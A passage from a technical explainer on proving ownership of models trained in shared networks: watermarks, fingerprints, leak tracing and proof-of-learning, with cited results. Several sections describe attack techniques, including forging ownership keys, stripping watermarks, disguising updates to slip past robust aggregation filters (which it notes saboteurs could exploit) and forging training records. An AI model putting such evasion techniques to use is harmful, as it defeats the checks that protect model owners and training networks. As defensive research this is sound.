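| Matching bits required (of 64) | False-alarm chance per comparison | Expected false alarms in 1,000,000 comparisons |
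|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 |
| 51 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.94 |
| 54 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| 56 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 |

To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole round below 1%, the network should require 54 matching bits. (Adding up the chances gives a valid upper limit even though comparisons that share a model or a key aren't independent.)

At that threshold, a 64-bit mark can lose up to 10 bits (16%) and still count. A 256-bit mark needs 173 matching bits to meet the same standard, so it can lose 83 (32%). The longer mark is better if the layer has room for it.

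Trigger prompts need more care, because an honest model may give the expected answer anyway. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the highest-scoring honest models matched 10% of the randomly chosen labels on one ten-class image task and 15% on another. LoRAGuard's classifier has only two possible answers, so a verifier should put "rdc" into many clearly positive reviews and check that the answer changes when the word is removed.

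With a language model, the owner can draw the expected answer to each trigger at random from a list of 1,000 words. A model that wasn't copied from the owner's then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving that answer, however it tends to respond. Its chance of giving the expected answers to three such triggers is at most one in a billion.

### Detection after changes to the model

Most stolen models will have changed by the time a verifier sees them, even if the thief knows nothing about the mark. The thief may train the model further, prune it, quantize it (store the weights with fewer bits) or merge it with another.

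Weight marks have done well under such treatment. Uchida and colleagues found no wrong bits after further training or after pruning 65% of the marked layer's weights, and two wrong bits out of 256 after pruning 80%. Yao, Song and Jin repeated the further-training test with the same kind of mark on other image tasks and recovered 92% to 100% of the bits, well above the 173 bits needed. With their own method, NeuralMark, they recovered 100%. Uchida and colleagues expected quantization to do less damage than pruning, which seems plausible for a mark that depends on the signs of sums over hundreds of weights.

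Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe weight marks as known not to be robust, citing studies of deliberate attempts to remove them. Both findings can be true, because ordinary changes to a model rarely disturb a mark, while a thief who is looking for it can do much more. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't stolen.

Trigger marks also seem to survive ordinary changes to a model. LoRAGuard's marks were still detectable after further training on 1,500 examples. After pruning 90% of the weights in the language-model adapter, the subtraction trigger still worked almost every time and the addition trigger more than 80% of the time. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which directly generates the weights for a trigger mark, reports that its marks stayed effective after quantization. Most of the marked models kept their marks after further training on general instructions or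 medical conversations.

The results were worse for a mark carried by the text a model generates. The owner trains the model so that its ordinary writing contains a hidden statistical pattern. *MarkTune* (2025) reports how often a verifier detects such a pattern at a 1% false alarm rate: 96.4% for the unchanged model, 83.8% after pruning 20% of the weights, 75.4% after quantization to 8 bits and 58.4% after merging with another model. Text quality hardly changed in any of these cases, so a thief would lose little by altering the model in these ways.

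Developers routinely quantize models to make them cheaper to run, so losing a fifth of detections to quantization is a practical problem. The 1% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a large network, where a million comparisons would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more altered copies, unless the verifier collected more text for each test.

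### Keys made after the fact

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the owner chose the key before the suspect's weights existed, or at least without looking at them. A dishonest claimant can instead take an honest node's weights, pick any message, and search for a key that reads it out. This is easy because each bit only needs a row of numbers whose weighted sum has the right sign. Yao, Song and Jin found that such made-up keys matched 100% of the bits under the 2017 scheme, without any change to the model.

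NeuralMark makes false ownership claims harder by computing the message from the key with a hash function, b = H(K). A claimant can't choose the message first and then fit a key to it, because any change to the key also changes the message unpredictably. Randomly generated marks matched about 49% of the bits, close to the 50% expected by chance.

But a claimant can still try many keys. At a threshold of 54 bits out of 64, about one key in 100 million passes, and a computer can test that many. That threshold protects honest models from accidental matches, but it is too low to stop a deliberate search. NeuralMark therefore requires 226 matches out of 256, or 88.28%. A random key has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of reaching that, which makes a search infeasible.

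The more general solution is to publish a commitment to the key before anybody else has the weights. In Liu and colleagues' model of an ownership claim, the accuser commits to their identity, their model and the triggers with their expected answers, and this commitment must be dated earlier than the suspect's. A key fitted to somebody else's finished model will be too late. Liu and colleagues note that most published schemes don't require a date and that some don't mention commitments at all.

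Passports are another attempt to tie a model to its owner. *SEAL* (2025), a paper on weight watermarks for LoRA adapters, explains that the owner inserts an extra layer that works correctly only with a secret, the passport. The model performs normally with the right passport but loses accuracy with a wrong one. Liu and colleagues cite later work in which attackers made substitute passports that preserved the accuracy, so a working passport doesn't prove ownership without a registration date either.

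A thief can also embed a second mark in the stolen copy, which then carries both. Yao, Song and Jin argue that this doesn't help the thief much, because the owner can produce a version with only the original mark, while the thief can't produce one with only the new mark. The argument holds as long as the original mark survives. In early tests by Uchida and colleagues, a second mark corrupted between 0.4% and 30.9% of the original bits, depending on the layer. The worst case leaves about 177 of 256 bits intact, which is just above the 173 needed for a million comparisons but below NeuralMark's stricter limit.

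When Yao, Song and Jin embedded a second mark far more strongly, the match for the 2017 scheme fell to 54%, close to chance, while NeuralMark stayed at 100%. The difference arises because NeuralMark's hashed message also selects the weights that carry the mark. The owner keeps only the weights at positions where the message has a 1, and repeats this several times, so two people with different messages write mostly to different weights.

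### Claims prepared in advance

Registration dates stop a claimant who waits until a model exists, but someone can still prepare a claim that will fit models nobody has trained yet.

Liu and colleagues showed how a dishonest accuser can make honestly trained image classifiers appear to carry the accuser's watermark. Different classifiers tend to make the same mistakes on images with certain small distortions. The accuser can train a few models, find distortions that fool all of them, and register the distorted images as triggers. Models that honest people train later will often make the same mistakes on those images.

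They tested this against two thresholds a verifier might reasonably choose, a lenient one set at the highest score among honest models and a strict one set at the lowest score among known copies. For the original trigger scheme on CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset, these were 10% and 48%. Honest models gave the accuser's chosen answers to between 94% and 99% of the prepared triggers. The method also worked against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which scored 68.4%, above the strict threshold of 59%. Once the accuser had trained the helper models, preparing the triggers took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

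These tests used images, and the rates may differ for language models. But the weakness is general, because when the accuser chooses the triggers, nobody can be sure they are as unusual as the accuser says.

A verifier can train several honest models itself and reject any set of triggers that wrongly flags them as stolen, but this would take a lot of compute for a small node. Alternatively, as Liu and colleagues also suggest, the verifier can choose the triggers. In a network, the owner could first commit to a secret. The network would then publish a random number, and a hash of both would determine the triggers and their answers. The owner couldn't steer the choice, and a thief wouldn't know the result.

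The keys of weight marks need the same precaution. If a claimant registers a key that fits a popular public base model, every model fine-tuned from that base may appear to carry the claimant's mark, because its weights will be almost the same. Computing the key from a hash of a secret and a random number drawn later would prevent this. Reading the mark only from the adapter would also help.

### Identifying copies without a watermark

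A fingerprint uses a feature the model already has, so the owner doesn't have to change the training and the model loses no quality. The owner can also look for one after the theft. It is hard to find a feature that is specific to one training run and not shared by all models for the same task.

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, looked for such features in private adapters on public base models. PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) is the group of methods that includes LoRA. The verifier sends the same inputs to the suspect's service and to its own copy of the base model, then subtracts one set of outputs from the other to isolate the adapter's effect. It summarises these differences in a signature and compares the signatures of two services.

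The test of whether two services used the same adapter was demanding, because the non-matching adapters had the same base, task, type and rank as the matching ones and differed only in having been trained separately. They were much like the entries of two honest contestants in the same competition. The base was BERT, an older language model, and the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a setting meant to catch 95% of true matches, the method wrongly matched 10% of the separately trained pairs. Across all settings, a true match scored higher than a false one 94% of the time.

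That signal is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but a 10% false-alarm rate is much too high to support an accusation. In the earlier example of a 200-entry contest, it would produce nearly 2,000 false matches among the 19,900 pairs even if everyone were honest. The result also comes from only five test services, and the verifier needs exactly the same base model as the service and access to the service's full numerical scores. In a related experiment on identifying the type of adapter, accuracy fell to chance when the service returned only its final answer.

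Another approach uses the order of a model's training examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize later examples better than earlier ones. The owner shuffles the training data and records the order. The verifier then measures the probability that the suspect's model assigns to each example in a sample of this data, and calculates how strongly that probability depends on the example's position in the owner's run.

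To test whether the result could be chance, the verifier shuffles the recorded positions many times and repeats the calculation. If only 1 in 1,000 random orders gives as strong a relationship as the real order, the false-alarm chance is about 0.1%. With m shuffles, the smallest false-alarm chance the test can establish is 1/(m + 1). The one-in-100-million standard from the contest example would therefore take about 100 million shuffles, although the verifier needs to query the model only once per example.

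The test is unlikely to flag an honestly trained model, because two people who train on the same data will normally shuffle it differently. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* notes that the statistical evidence is exact regardless of what the data contain. Its experiments covered more than 40 models fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families. An owner could apply the same test to an adapter by recording the order of its fine-tuning examples.

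The test can flag honest models if a contest hands out a training script with a fixed random seed, because all contestants may then see the data in the same order. A dishonest claimant could also query somebody else's model, sort the examples by how well the model has memorized them, and present that as the original training order. The owner should therefore commit to the order before training, as with a watermark key.

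Some fingerprints only show that two models belong to the same family. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee examined 182 model variants using only the probability a service reports for each piece of text. They could usually tell whether a service ran a descendant of a given model, but not which descendant. In a contest where everyone fine-tunes the same base, that test would match every entry.

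Fingerprints can also support false claims prepared in advance. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an accuser who constructs a fingerprint that many unrelated models share, registers it early, and then claims models that other people register later. It found that existing fingerprinting methods were vulnerable to this attack. Fingerprinting avoids the utility loss of a watermark, but the owner still has to register the fingerprint in advance, and the verifier still has to check how the owner made it.

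### The seven cases

A watermark makes an exact copy (case 1) easy to attribute because every bit or answer is intact. Hashing finds the copy with less computation, but the watermark adds evidence of whose model it was. The watermark has to be in the file before anyone else receives the file.

Watermarking is clearly better than comparing digests for detecting copies with small changes (case 2), because these copies usually keep their marks. Rounding and slight noise rarely change the sign of a sum over many weights. Rewriting the weights in an equivalent form doesn't change the trigger answers, but it can scramble a weight mark unless the verifier reads the mark from a quantity that the rewriting doesn't change, such as BA.

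The same goes for copies trained further (case 3), where most of the marks tested remained readable. The mark shows that the suspect started from the owner's weights but not how much work the suspect added, so it isn't enough to divide the credit between them.

In case 4, the thief takes the weights and registers them before the owner does, so under a first-committer rule the owner is judged the thief. A watermark can correct this if the owner registered its key before training began, because the file then contains a mark whose key is older than the thief's entry. The network's rules would have to count the key's date. If the owner registers the key only after the theft, a verifier can't distinguish it from a key made to fit the stolen file.

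Trigger prompts are most useful when a model leaks outside the network (case 5), because the owner can query the outsider's service without having its weight file. To check for a mark in the weights, the owner needs the file. Uchida and colleagues also suggest giving each recipient a copy with a different mark, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. With adapters, the owner could add a different small watermark adapter to each copy. This is harder in joint training, where all nodes must hold the same weights.

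An independently trained model (case 6) will almost never match a long random mark at a properly chosen threshold, even if it behaves like the owner's model. But models with a shared ancestor can match. If the owner publishes a marked model and two people legitimately build on it, both results may carry the mark. The verifier has to check whether the rules and the licence allowed that use before accusing either person of theft.

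A false accusation (case 7) is the most serious problem for watermarks. In the older weight-based scheme, a claimant can make a key that perfectly matches any published model, unless keys need a registration date. A network that uses watermarks as evidence needs to require that date, to rule out keys made after the model was published, and also to limit the claimant's choice of keys or triggers, to rule out false claims prepared beforehand.

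## Watermarks when many parties train one model

An owner who trains alone can keep training until the watermark is readable. In joint training, a node controls only its own update, which the network averages with everyone else's. A node may want a watermark to prove that it contributed to the finished model, for instance to claim a share of the income, and that watermark must survive the averaging. The group may also want to find out which participant leaked the model, which requires giving each participant a copy with a different watermark.

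Most research on watermarking jointly trained models concerns federated learning, in which a central server sends a model to the nodes, each node trains it on private data, and the server averages their updates. Networks without a server also average updates, so the findings on averaging should largely apply to them, but the findings on leak tracing depend much more on the server.

### Dilution

Suppose 20 nodes train a model together, and one of them tries to write a watermark bit of 1 into the weights. The bit is 1 if a secret weighted sum of the weights is zero or more, and the sum starts at −1. The node trains its own copy until the sum is +1, while the other 19 nodes leave it at −1. Averaging the 20 copies gives a sum of (1 − 19)/20 = −0.9, so the bit is still 0.

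The node can repeat this every round. Each round closes 5% of the remaining distance to +1, so the sum passes zero after 14 rounds. This assumes that the other nodes' training doesn't affect the sum. If their training returned it to −1 every round, it would never rise above −0.9. The node could make its contribution 20 times larger to cancel out the averaging, but its update would look very different from the others.

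Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, measured how marks fade as more parties train a model together. They tested FedIPR, an older scheme that uses both weight marks and trigger marks, on a model split between a server and the nodes. The model classified small images of clothing.

| Nodes | Weight-mark bits read correctly | Expected answers to triggers |
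|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| 30 | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| 40 | 61.5% | 57.2% |
| 50 | 58.5% | 31.3% |

The weight marks were nearly useless with 50 nodes, because reading them was little more accurate than guessing, which would get half the bits right. On another image task, however, 95.4% of the bits were still correct with 50 nodes, so marks don't disappear at a fixed group size.

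### Collisions between marks

Dilution probably doesn't explain all of this decline, because marks from different nodes can also conflict. According to *FLClear* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), weight marks compete for the same limited set of weights, and trigger marks conflict when two nodes choose similar triggers but different answers.

The smallest layer in the 2017 tests of weight watermarks had 576 numbers that could carry a message. If 20 nodes each write 64 bits into such a layer, they impose 1,280 conditions on those 576 numbers. If the keys are random, almost certainly no set of weights meets all of them.

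In FLClear, each node picks a secret vector and a recognisable picture instead of assigning bits to weights. It then trains the shared image classifier so that running the classifier backwards turns the vector into the picture. An ordinary layer computes y = xWᵀ + b, and the reversed layer computes (x − b)W with the same weights. The node minimises L = L_main + λL_c, where L_main is the loss on the real task and λ sets the strength of the mark. L_c falls when the model produces the picture from vectors close to the secret one, and rises when it produces the picture from other vectors.

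To check a claim, a verifier runs the model backwards and compares the result with the registered picture using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. With 10 to 50 nodes, the similarity stayed above 0.9 on most of the four image tasks. On the hardest task, it fell from 0.91 to 0.88. The marks added 1.7 to 5.3 seconds to each training round and slowed convergence.

Gu and colleagues also tried to forge marks by searching for a different vector that produces a node's picture. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, none of the 300 attempts in any reported setting succeeded. At 0.7, up to a third succeeded on the easiest task. But a threshold of 0.9 would reject some genuine marks on the hardest task, so a verifier needs to set the threshold separately for each task.

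The forgers could adjust only the vector. A real claimant also supplies private normalisation statistics that the reversed model needs. Forgery may be easier if the forger can choose these too, so a network should require nodes to register both the vector and the statistics in advance. So far, FLClear works only for image classifiers, and Gu and colleagues tested it only with aggregation rules that use every node's update.

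### Rules that discard unusual updates

An open network can't use every update, because a single saboteur could submit an enormous one and ruin the model. Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of such updates, often by discarding those that differ most from the rest. A watermarked update also differs from the rest, so these rules may discard it too.

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) tested this with language models in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*. The marking nodes trained on text that another language model had written with a statistical watermark. At each position, a secret key and the preceding words determine a subset of the vocabulary, for example a quarter of it, and the writing model raises the scores of those words by δ. A model trained on this text learns a slight preference for the same words.

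To test a suspect model, a verifier counts how many of the model's N predictions fall in the selected part of the vocabulary. If the model never trained on the marked text, the count should follow a binomial distribution with N trials and probability 1/4. The p-value is the chance that such a model would produce a count at least as high as the one observed.

Two of the 30 nodes used marked text. With plain averaging, the p-value was as low as 10⁻²⁴, although the smallest model tested showed no clear signal on general web text. The server then switched to RandEigen, a robust rule that repeatedly examines the updates along random directions and removes outliers until the spread stabilises. RandEigen guarantees a result within a distance of order √(εv) of the honest average, where ε is the share of bad updates and v is the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. This bound doesn't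 grow with the number of weights.

With RandEigen, the p-values were between 0.23 and 0.61, so the marks were undetectable. They were still undetectable when nine of the 30 nodes used marked text, although plain averaging then gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. The model's loss rose by at most 0.34%, so a server could remove the marks with almost no effect on quality.

Strengthening the mark made marked updates easier to filter out. About 22% of them escaped the filter with δ = 1, but fewer than 1% did with δ = 5. Some of the difference between marked and ordinary updates came from using machine-written text, because the filter also caught updates trained on unmarked machine-written text when the other nodes trained on human writing.

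Huang and colleagues describe the server as an adversary that wants to remove the marks, but an honest server that only wants to stop sabotage would remove them too. Gauntlet, described earlier, instead scores updates by how far they lower the loss, so these results don't show whether marked updates would pass its test.

### Hiding the mark from the filter

The same researchers later proposed CAMOMARK, a way around the filter, in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026). They argue that small changes can produce a detectable mark if they keep pushing in the same direction, without a large change in any one round.

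A marking node first trains a private copy of the model on ordinary text to estimate what an unremarkable gradient looks like. (A gradient is the direction in which training wants to move the weights.) The node then leaves the words of the marked text unchanged but adjusts their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. It looks for embeddings E that minimise

‖g(E) − g_ref‖² + λ(1 − cos(E, E₀)).

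Here g(E) is the gradient from the marked text, g_ref is the estimated ordinary gradient, and E₀ is the original set of embeddings. Reducing the first term makes the update look ordinary, while reducing the second preserves the mark by keeping the embeddings close to E₀.

The table gives the p-values on a set of instructions and answers. Two of the 30 nodes had marked text, and each tested only for its own mark, so the marked text in any one test was 3.3% of the training data.

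| Mark and aggregation rule | Pythia (410M) | Qwen (600M) | LLaMA (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mark, plain averaging | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ordinary mark, Filtering | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Ordinary mark, No-Regret | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴³ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ordinary mark, RandEigen | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| CAMOMARK, RandEigen | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0036 |

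Ordinary marks get past Filtering and No-Regret because these older robust rules don't achieve their theoretical guarantees on models of this size. CAMOMARK was the only mark in these tests that gave p-values below 0.05 under RandEigen for every model. Its p-values on general web text were also below 0.05, though only just, ranging from 0.019 to 0.046.

A p-value threshold of 0.05 is too lenient for settling disputes. If 30 nodes each tested a model that had used none of their text, an average of 1.5 would wrongly claim a contribution. Nodes can get stronger evidence by pooling their keys. With four marking nodes, the pooled p-value was 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for Qwen but 0.025 for Pythia. With three, Pythia's was 0.10, too high to count as a detection. Pooling can show that the group contributed, but not that any particular member did.

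The weaker marks were easier to remove afterwards. Further training or pruning raised several p-values above 0.05, mostly for Pythia, when each node tested alone. When the two nodes pooled their keys, every p-value stayed below 0.05 after further training, after pruning of up to 40% of the weights, and after distillation, which trains a model on another's answers.

Huang and colleagues consider the effect on model quality minor. Perplexity on general text rose by at most 1.6%, but in one of the six settings, Qwen's accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 34.9% with unmarked data and plain averaging to 27.9% with CAMOMARK and RandEigen. The researchers attribute the overall loss of quality to RandEigen, but Qwen scored 33.2% with RandEigen and an ordinary mark, so CAMOMARK may have caused part of this drop.

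The method also takes a lot of computation. Adjusting the embeddings took up to 20 seconds per batch on Pythia, the smallest model. If the nodes divided the data equally, each had about 40 batches, so the adjustment would take up to 13 minutes every fifth round, or about 13 hours over the whole run.

A network might also have good reason to forbid such camouflage, since a saboteur could presumably use it to hide a harmful update. Nodes that want credit for their data would then need the network to recognise marks openly or record contributions some other way.

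### What a contribution mark proves

A mark in the finished model shows that somebody trained it on the marked data, but not how much a node improved the model or whether the node did all its assigned work. A node could leave a readable mark by training only on its marked examples.

Watermarks can still expose nodes that do no training. In RISE, Tang and colleagues' scheme for split models, the server writes bits into its own layers and each node trains on a few trigger images. In one test with three honest nodes, a fourth node returned its part of the model untrained, and a fifth tried to reconstruct a working trigger from the model. The fourth node's declared triggers worked about 0% of the time and the fifth's about 18.5%, compared with over 99% for honest nodes in a separate ten-node test.

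As with other trigger marks, a node needs a new trigger for each check. A node that submits another node's update unchanged would also fail the check, because the update carries the other node's mark.

### Tracing a leak with individual copies

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, describe a way for a server to give each node a differently marked copy without training a separate mark for each one. It works as follows:

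1. The server trains the embedding of one trigger word until the word produces a prearranged answer. All other weights stay fixed. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this changes only 4,096 numbers.
2. Each node signs a message, and a hash of the signature selects a word from the model's vocabulary as that node's trigger.
3. Before sending a copy to a node, the server gives the node's trigger word the trained embedding and restores the original embedding of the first trigger word.
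4. The nodes train only adapters or similar small additions and return those. The server averages them, briefly trains the result to reinforce the mark, and sends it out again.

The individual marks are in the embeddings, which the nodes neither train nor send back, so averaging can't dilute them or make them collide. If a suspicious model appears, the server queries it with every node's trigger. It names a node only if that node's trigger works at least 90% of the time and no other node's trigger does.

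With ten nodes, the correct trigger worked between 95.2% and 100% of the time across 11 datasets, whether the nodes had similar or different data. In the two question-answering tasks that Zhao and colleagues plotted, other nodes' triggers worked less than 10% of the time. Performance on the main task mostly changed by no more than 1–2%. The largest drop was on questions about images, where accuracy fell from 49.7% to 46.3%.

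After further training on other data, the triggers still worked at least about 90% of the time in almost all cases. They also survived pruning of up to 30% of the weights, and pruning more than that made the model worse than it was before joint training. After quantization, the triggers still worked more than 95% of the time. When a node added a second mark in the same way, the original still worked 98.4% of the time and the new one 99.7%. Zhao and colleagues propose that a certification authority record the date of each mark to settle which came first.

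These tests assume that nodes don't know about the marks and don't cooperate with one another. If the base model is public, a node that does know can easily remove its mark. It can compare its copy's embeddings with the public ones, find the word whose embedding differs, and restore the original numbers. It can also leak only the adapter, which is the same for every node, so it doesn't identify anyone. This is a serious weakness in networks where adapters are the main thing worth stealing.

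### Making removal costly

*FedOT* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar weakness in image generators. It uses Stable Diffusion, in which one component creates a compressed version of the image and a decoder turns this into pixels. The nodes train only the first component, so the server puts a 48-bit mark in each node's decoder. Sixteen bits identify the group and 32 identify the node, and a verifier can read them from the generated images.

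A thief can remove such a mark by replacing the decoder with the public version. When Cheng and colleagues did this to an existing scheme, detection fell from 99.4% to zero, with no loss of image quality.

FedOT therefore changes how the model represents images before joint training begins. In the preferred version, the compressed data represent the negative of each image, and the marked decoder turns it back into a positive. The other component learns to use this representation, so it is no longer compatible with the public decoder.

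Replacing the decoder still erased the mark completely, but it also made the images much worse, raising their FID (an image-quality measure where lower is better) from 20.4 to 40.5. The original model, before any joint training, had an FID of 23.0, so a thief would have gotten better images from that model. With the marked decoder in place, FedOT detected the node-specific part of the mark in 93.2% of cases.

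This protection removed more than half of the improvement from joint training, which lowered the FID from 23.0 to 16.7 without the changed representation but only to 20.4 with it. Preparing the representation took about 24 hours on four high-end graphics cards, and each node's decoder took another five minutes. A thief may also be able to get around the protection. Cheng and colleagues observed that the public decoder produced images with inverted brightness, which a thief could perhaps correct by inverting the brightness again.

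### Trusting whoever makes the copies

Both tracing schemes rely on an honest server. The server makes every marked copy, so it could leak one itself and blame the node that received it, and the mark would look the same either way. Registering the marks in advance doesn't help, because it only proves which copy leaked, not who leaked it. A verifier should therefore treat a node's mark as evidence against both the node and the server, unless the server can show that only the node had access to that copy.

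Some networks have a party that could make individual copies. In the Agora run, the operator's own nodes did the averaging. The operator could presumably mark the stages it sent out, but each contributor held only one stage, so a mark would have to be readable from that stage alone.

Without such a party, individual marks don't work. In the Covenant-72B run, for instance, every node computed the new model itself, so any node could have ignored a marked copy and used its own unmarked one.

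A network in which all nodes hold the same weights still has a few options:

- **A shared mark.** If all nodes add the same mark, their updates push in the same direction and averaging doesn't dilute it. The mark can show that a model came from the group. But every node then knows the key, so a leaker can look for the mark and try to remove it.
- **A fingerprint.** The group can commit to the order of its training data and later use the memorization test described earlier. This also identifies the run and not the leaker.
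- **Contribution marks.** Individual nodes can still mark their own data, provided the marks survive the aggregation rule.
- **The date of the leaked weights.** The shared weights change every round, so a leaked file may match the saved model from a particular round. This would rule out nodes that left before then, but not nodes that joined later and received an old checkpoint.

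## Proof-of-learning: who did the training

A watermark can connect a model to an owner's key, but it doesn't show who trained it. Proof-of-learning tries to show this with evidence that only the trainer should have. Training changes the weights in thousands of small steps, and the trainer can save the weights at some of them. A thief usually gets only the finished file. If both claim the model, a verifier can ask each of them to show how the weights were produced.

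Proof-of-learning assumes that the trainer has a record of the training that produced the weights, that a thief has only the final weights, and that forging a record that passes inspection takes at least as much computation as training. If all three assumptions hold, stealing a model saves no computation, because a thief with enough computing power to forge the record could have trained a model honestly.

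### What the trainer records

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the method. Their training record has four parts:

- checkpoints, saved every c training steps
- a list of the training examples used in each step
- a signature of those examples, so that the trainer can't substitute other data later
- the settings, such as the model's architecture, the learning rate (which controls the size of each step) and the method of choosing the starting weights

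Keeping this record doesn't change the training, so it doesn't make the model worse. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it or its signature with a date. This stops a thief from copying the record and claiming to have published it first. If the data are private, the trainer can withhold them until a verifier asks for them.

In joint training, a thief often has intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. In the Covenant-72B run, for instance, any node could have saved the shared model after every round. Replay could still show whether a particular node did its share of the training. A verifier who knows the shared starting weights and the node's assigned data can repeat its 30 steps and compare the result with the update the node submitted. An update that another node computed from different data shouldn't match.

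### How a verifier checks the record

The verifier decrypts the record and then takes four steps:

1. It tests the starting weights. An untrained model has random weights from a known distribution, so the verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, the verifier asks for that model's training record too.
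2. It calculates how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the training data).
3. For each selected move, it loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the signatures of the data, and repeats the c training steps that should lead to the next checkpoint. This is the replay.
4. It measures the distance between its own result and the recorded checkpoint, and rejects the record if the distance exceeds a tolerance δ.

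The test of the starting weights is quite sensitive. When Jia and colleagues applied it to two image classifiers, ResNet-20 failed after seven training steps on average and ResNet-50 after one, when both were still little better than guessing. A thief therefore can't easily present a trained model as a random starting point.

The verifier checks the largest steps because a forged record has to reach the stolen weights, which can require a large jump. In one test, Jia and colleagues joined the record of a short, genuine training run to a stolen model. The jump between the two was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, and far larger than any genuine step. Checking the largest step in each epoch would have found it, while checking the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

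Replay takes less computation than training only if the trainer saves checkpoints often. The classifiers trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 12 steps and the verifier replays one interval per epoch, the verifier repeats about 3% of the training. If the trainer saves only one checkpoint per epoch, the same check repeats the entire run.

The verifier also needs much more of the data than that 3% suggests, because the replayed steps use different examples in each epoch. Jia and colleagues give the expected share as 1 − (1 − Qc/S)ᴱ, where S is the number of steps per epoch and E is the number of epochs. With one 12-step interval in each of 200 epochs, this comes to 99.8% of the dataset. For a small node, downloading the data could be as much of an obstacle as the replay.

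### Why replay needs a tolerance

Two computers can run the same training step correctly and get slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among many small processors, and different hardware may combine the parts in a different order.

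Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so these differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues repeated the whole ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The new model's distance from the original was 95.5% of the distance between unrelated models. After a single step, it was about 0.1%.

The verifier therefore replays short intervals and sets δ above the largest difference that honest replay produces, but well below the distance between unrelated models. The right value depends on the hardware, model, data and interval length. The verifier will reject honest trainers if δ is too low and may accept forged proofs if it is too high.

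### Whether forging a record costs as much as training

Jia and colleagues defend this premise mainly by considering a thief who works backwards from the stolen weights. To find the weights one step earlier, the thief has to calculate at least one gradient, which is the main work of a training step. Going back through the whole run should therefore take at least as much computation as training. In their experiments, taking larger backward steps to save work soon produced errors, and the starting weights reached by going backwards failed the randomness test.

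The paper's abstract presents this as a result of analysis and experiments, but the text calls it a conjecture and limits it to one family of methods for reversing the training. The conjecture doesn't rule out forging a record some other way.

Later researchers found ways to forge training records with less computation. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2022 study, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, with showing that a forger can fabricate a plausible training path. All seven of the original paper's authors co-wrote a 2023 study titled *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that forged records had passed replay and that nobody had yet fixed this weakness.

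Several of the checks turned out to be insufficient:

- **Comparing weights within a tolerance.** A forger can use the room that the tolerance leaves for rounding differences.
- **Checking only the largest moves.** Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if the forger knows how many moves the verifier will check. They suggest checking more moves, adding random checks, and testing the model's performance along the way.
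- **Accepting the trainer's own training program.** If the verifier can run the program but can't inspect it, the program may secretly use the stolen weights.
- **Checking only the statistics of the path.** One scheme avoids the need for training data by measuring six properties of the checkpoints. Chang and colleagues compared an honest record with a forged one and found no difference on five of them. On the sixth, where honest records should have the lower value, the forged record scored 0.019 and the honest one 0.021.

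The forgeries took less computation than honest training. Chang and colleagues' 2024 preprint describes one kind as taking much less because it needs no gradient calculations. So in proof-of-learning as originally proposed, a record that passes the verifier's checks isn't good evidence that its holder did the training.

### Reconstructing data from the path

Chang and colleagues propose a different test, based on how much information a path contains about the training data. A forged path contains less than an honest one because the stolen weights determine much of it, whereas the data determine where each step goes in honest training. They express this as I(D; T) > I(D′; T′), where I is mutual information (a measure of how much one thing reveals about another), D and T are the honest data and path, and D′ and T′ are the forger's. They prove the inequality for forgeries that manipulate the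 training program, assuming that the forger has no more efficient way to train the model without using the stolen weights.

Nobody can measure this quantity directly for millions of weights, so the verifier uses an indirect test. After checking the starting weights, it generates a small artificial dataset and adjusts it until training on it reproduces parts of the recorded path. It then trains new models on the artificial data and tests them on real examples. If the path came from honest training, the artificial data should resemble real data and the new models should perform better. The verifier accepts the claimant whose record gives the highest average accuracy. The trainer doesn't have to reveal any training data.

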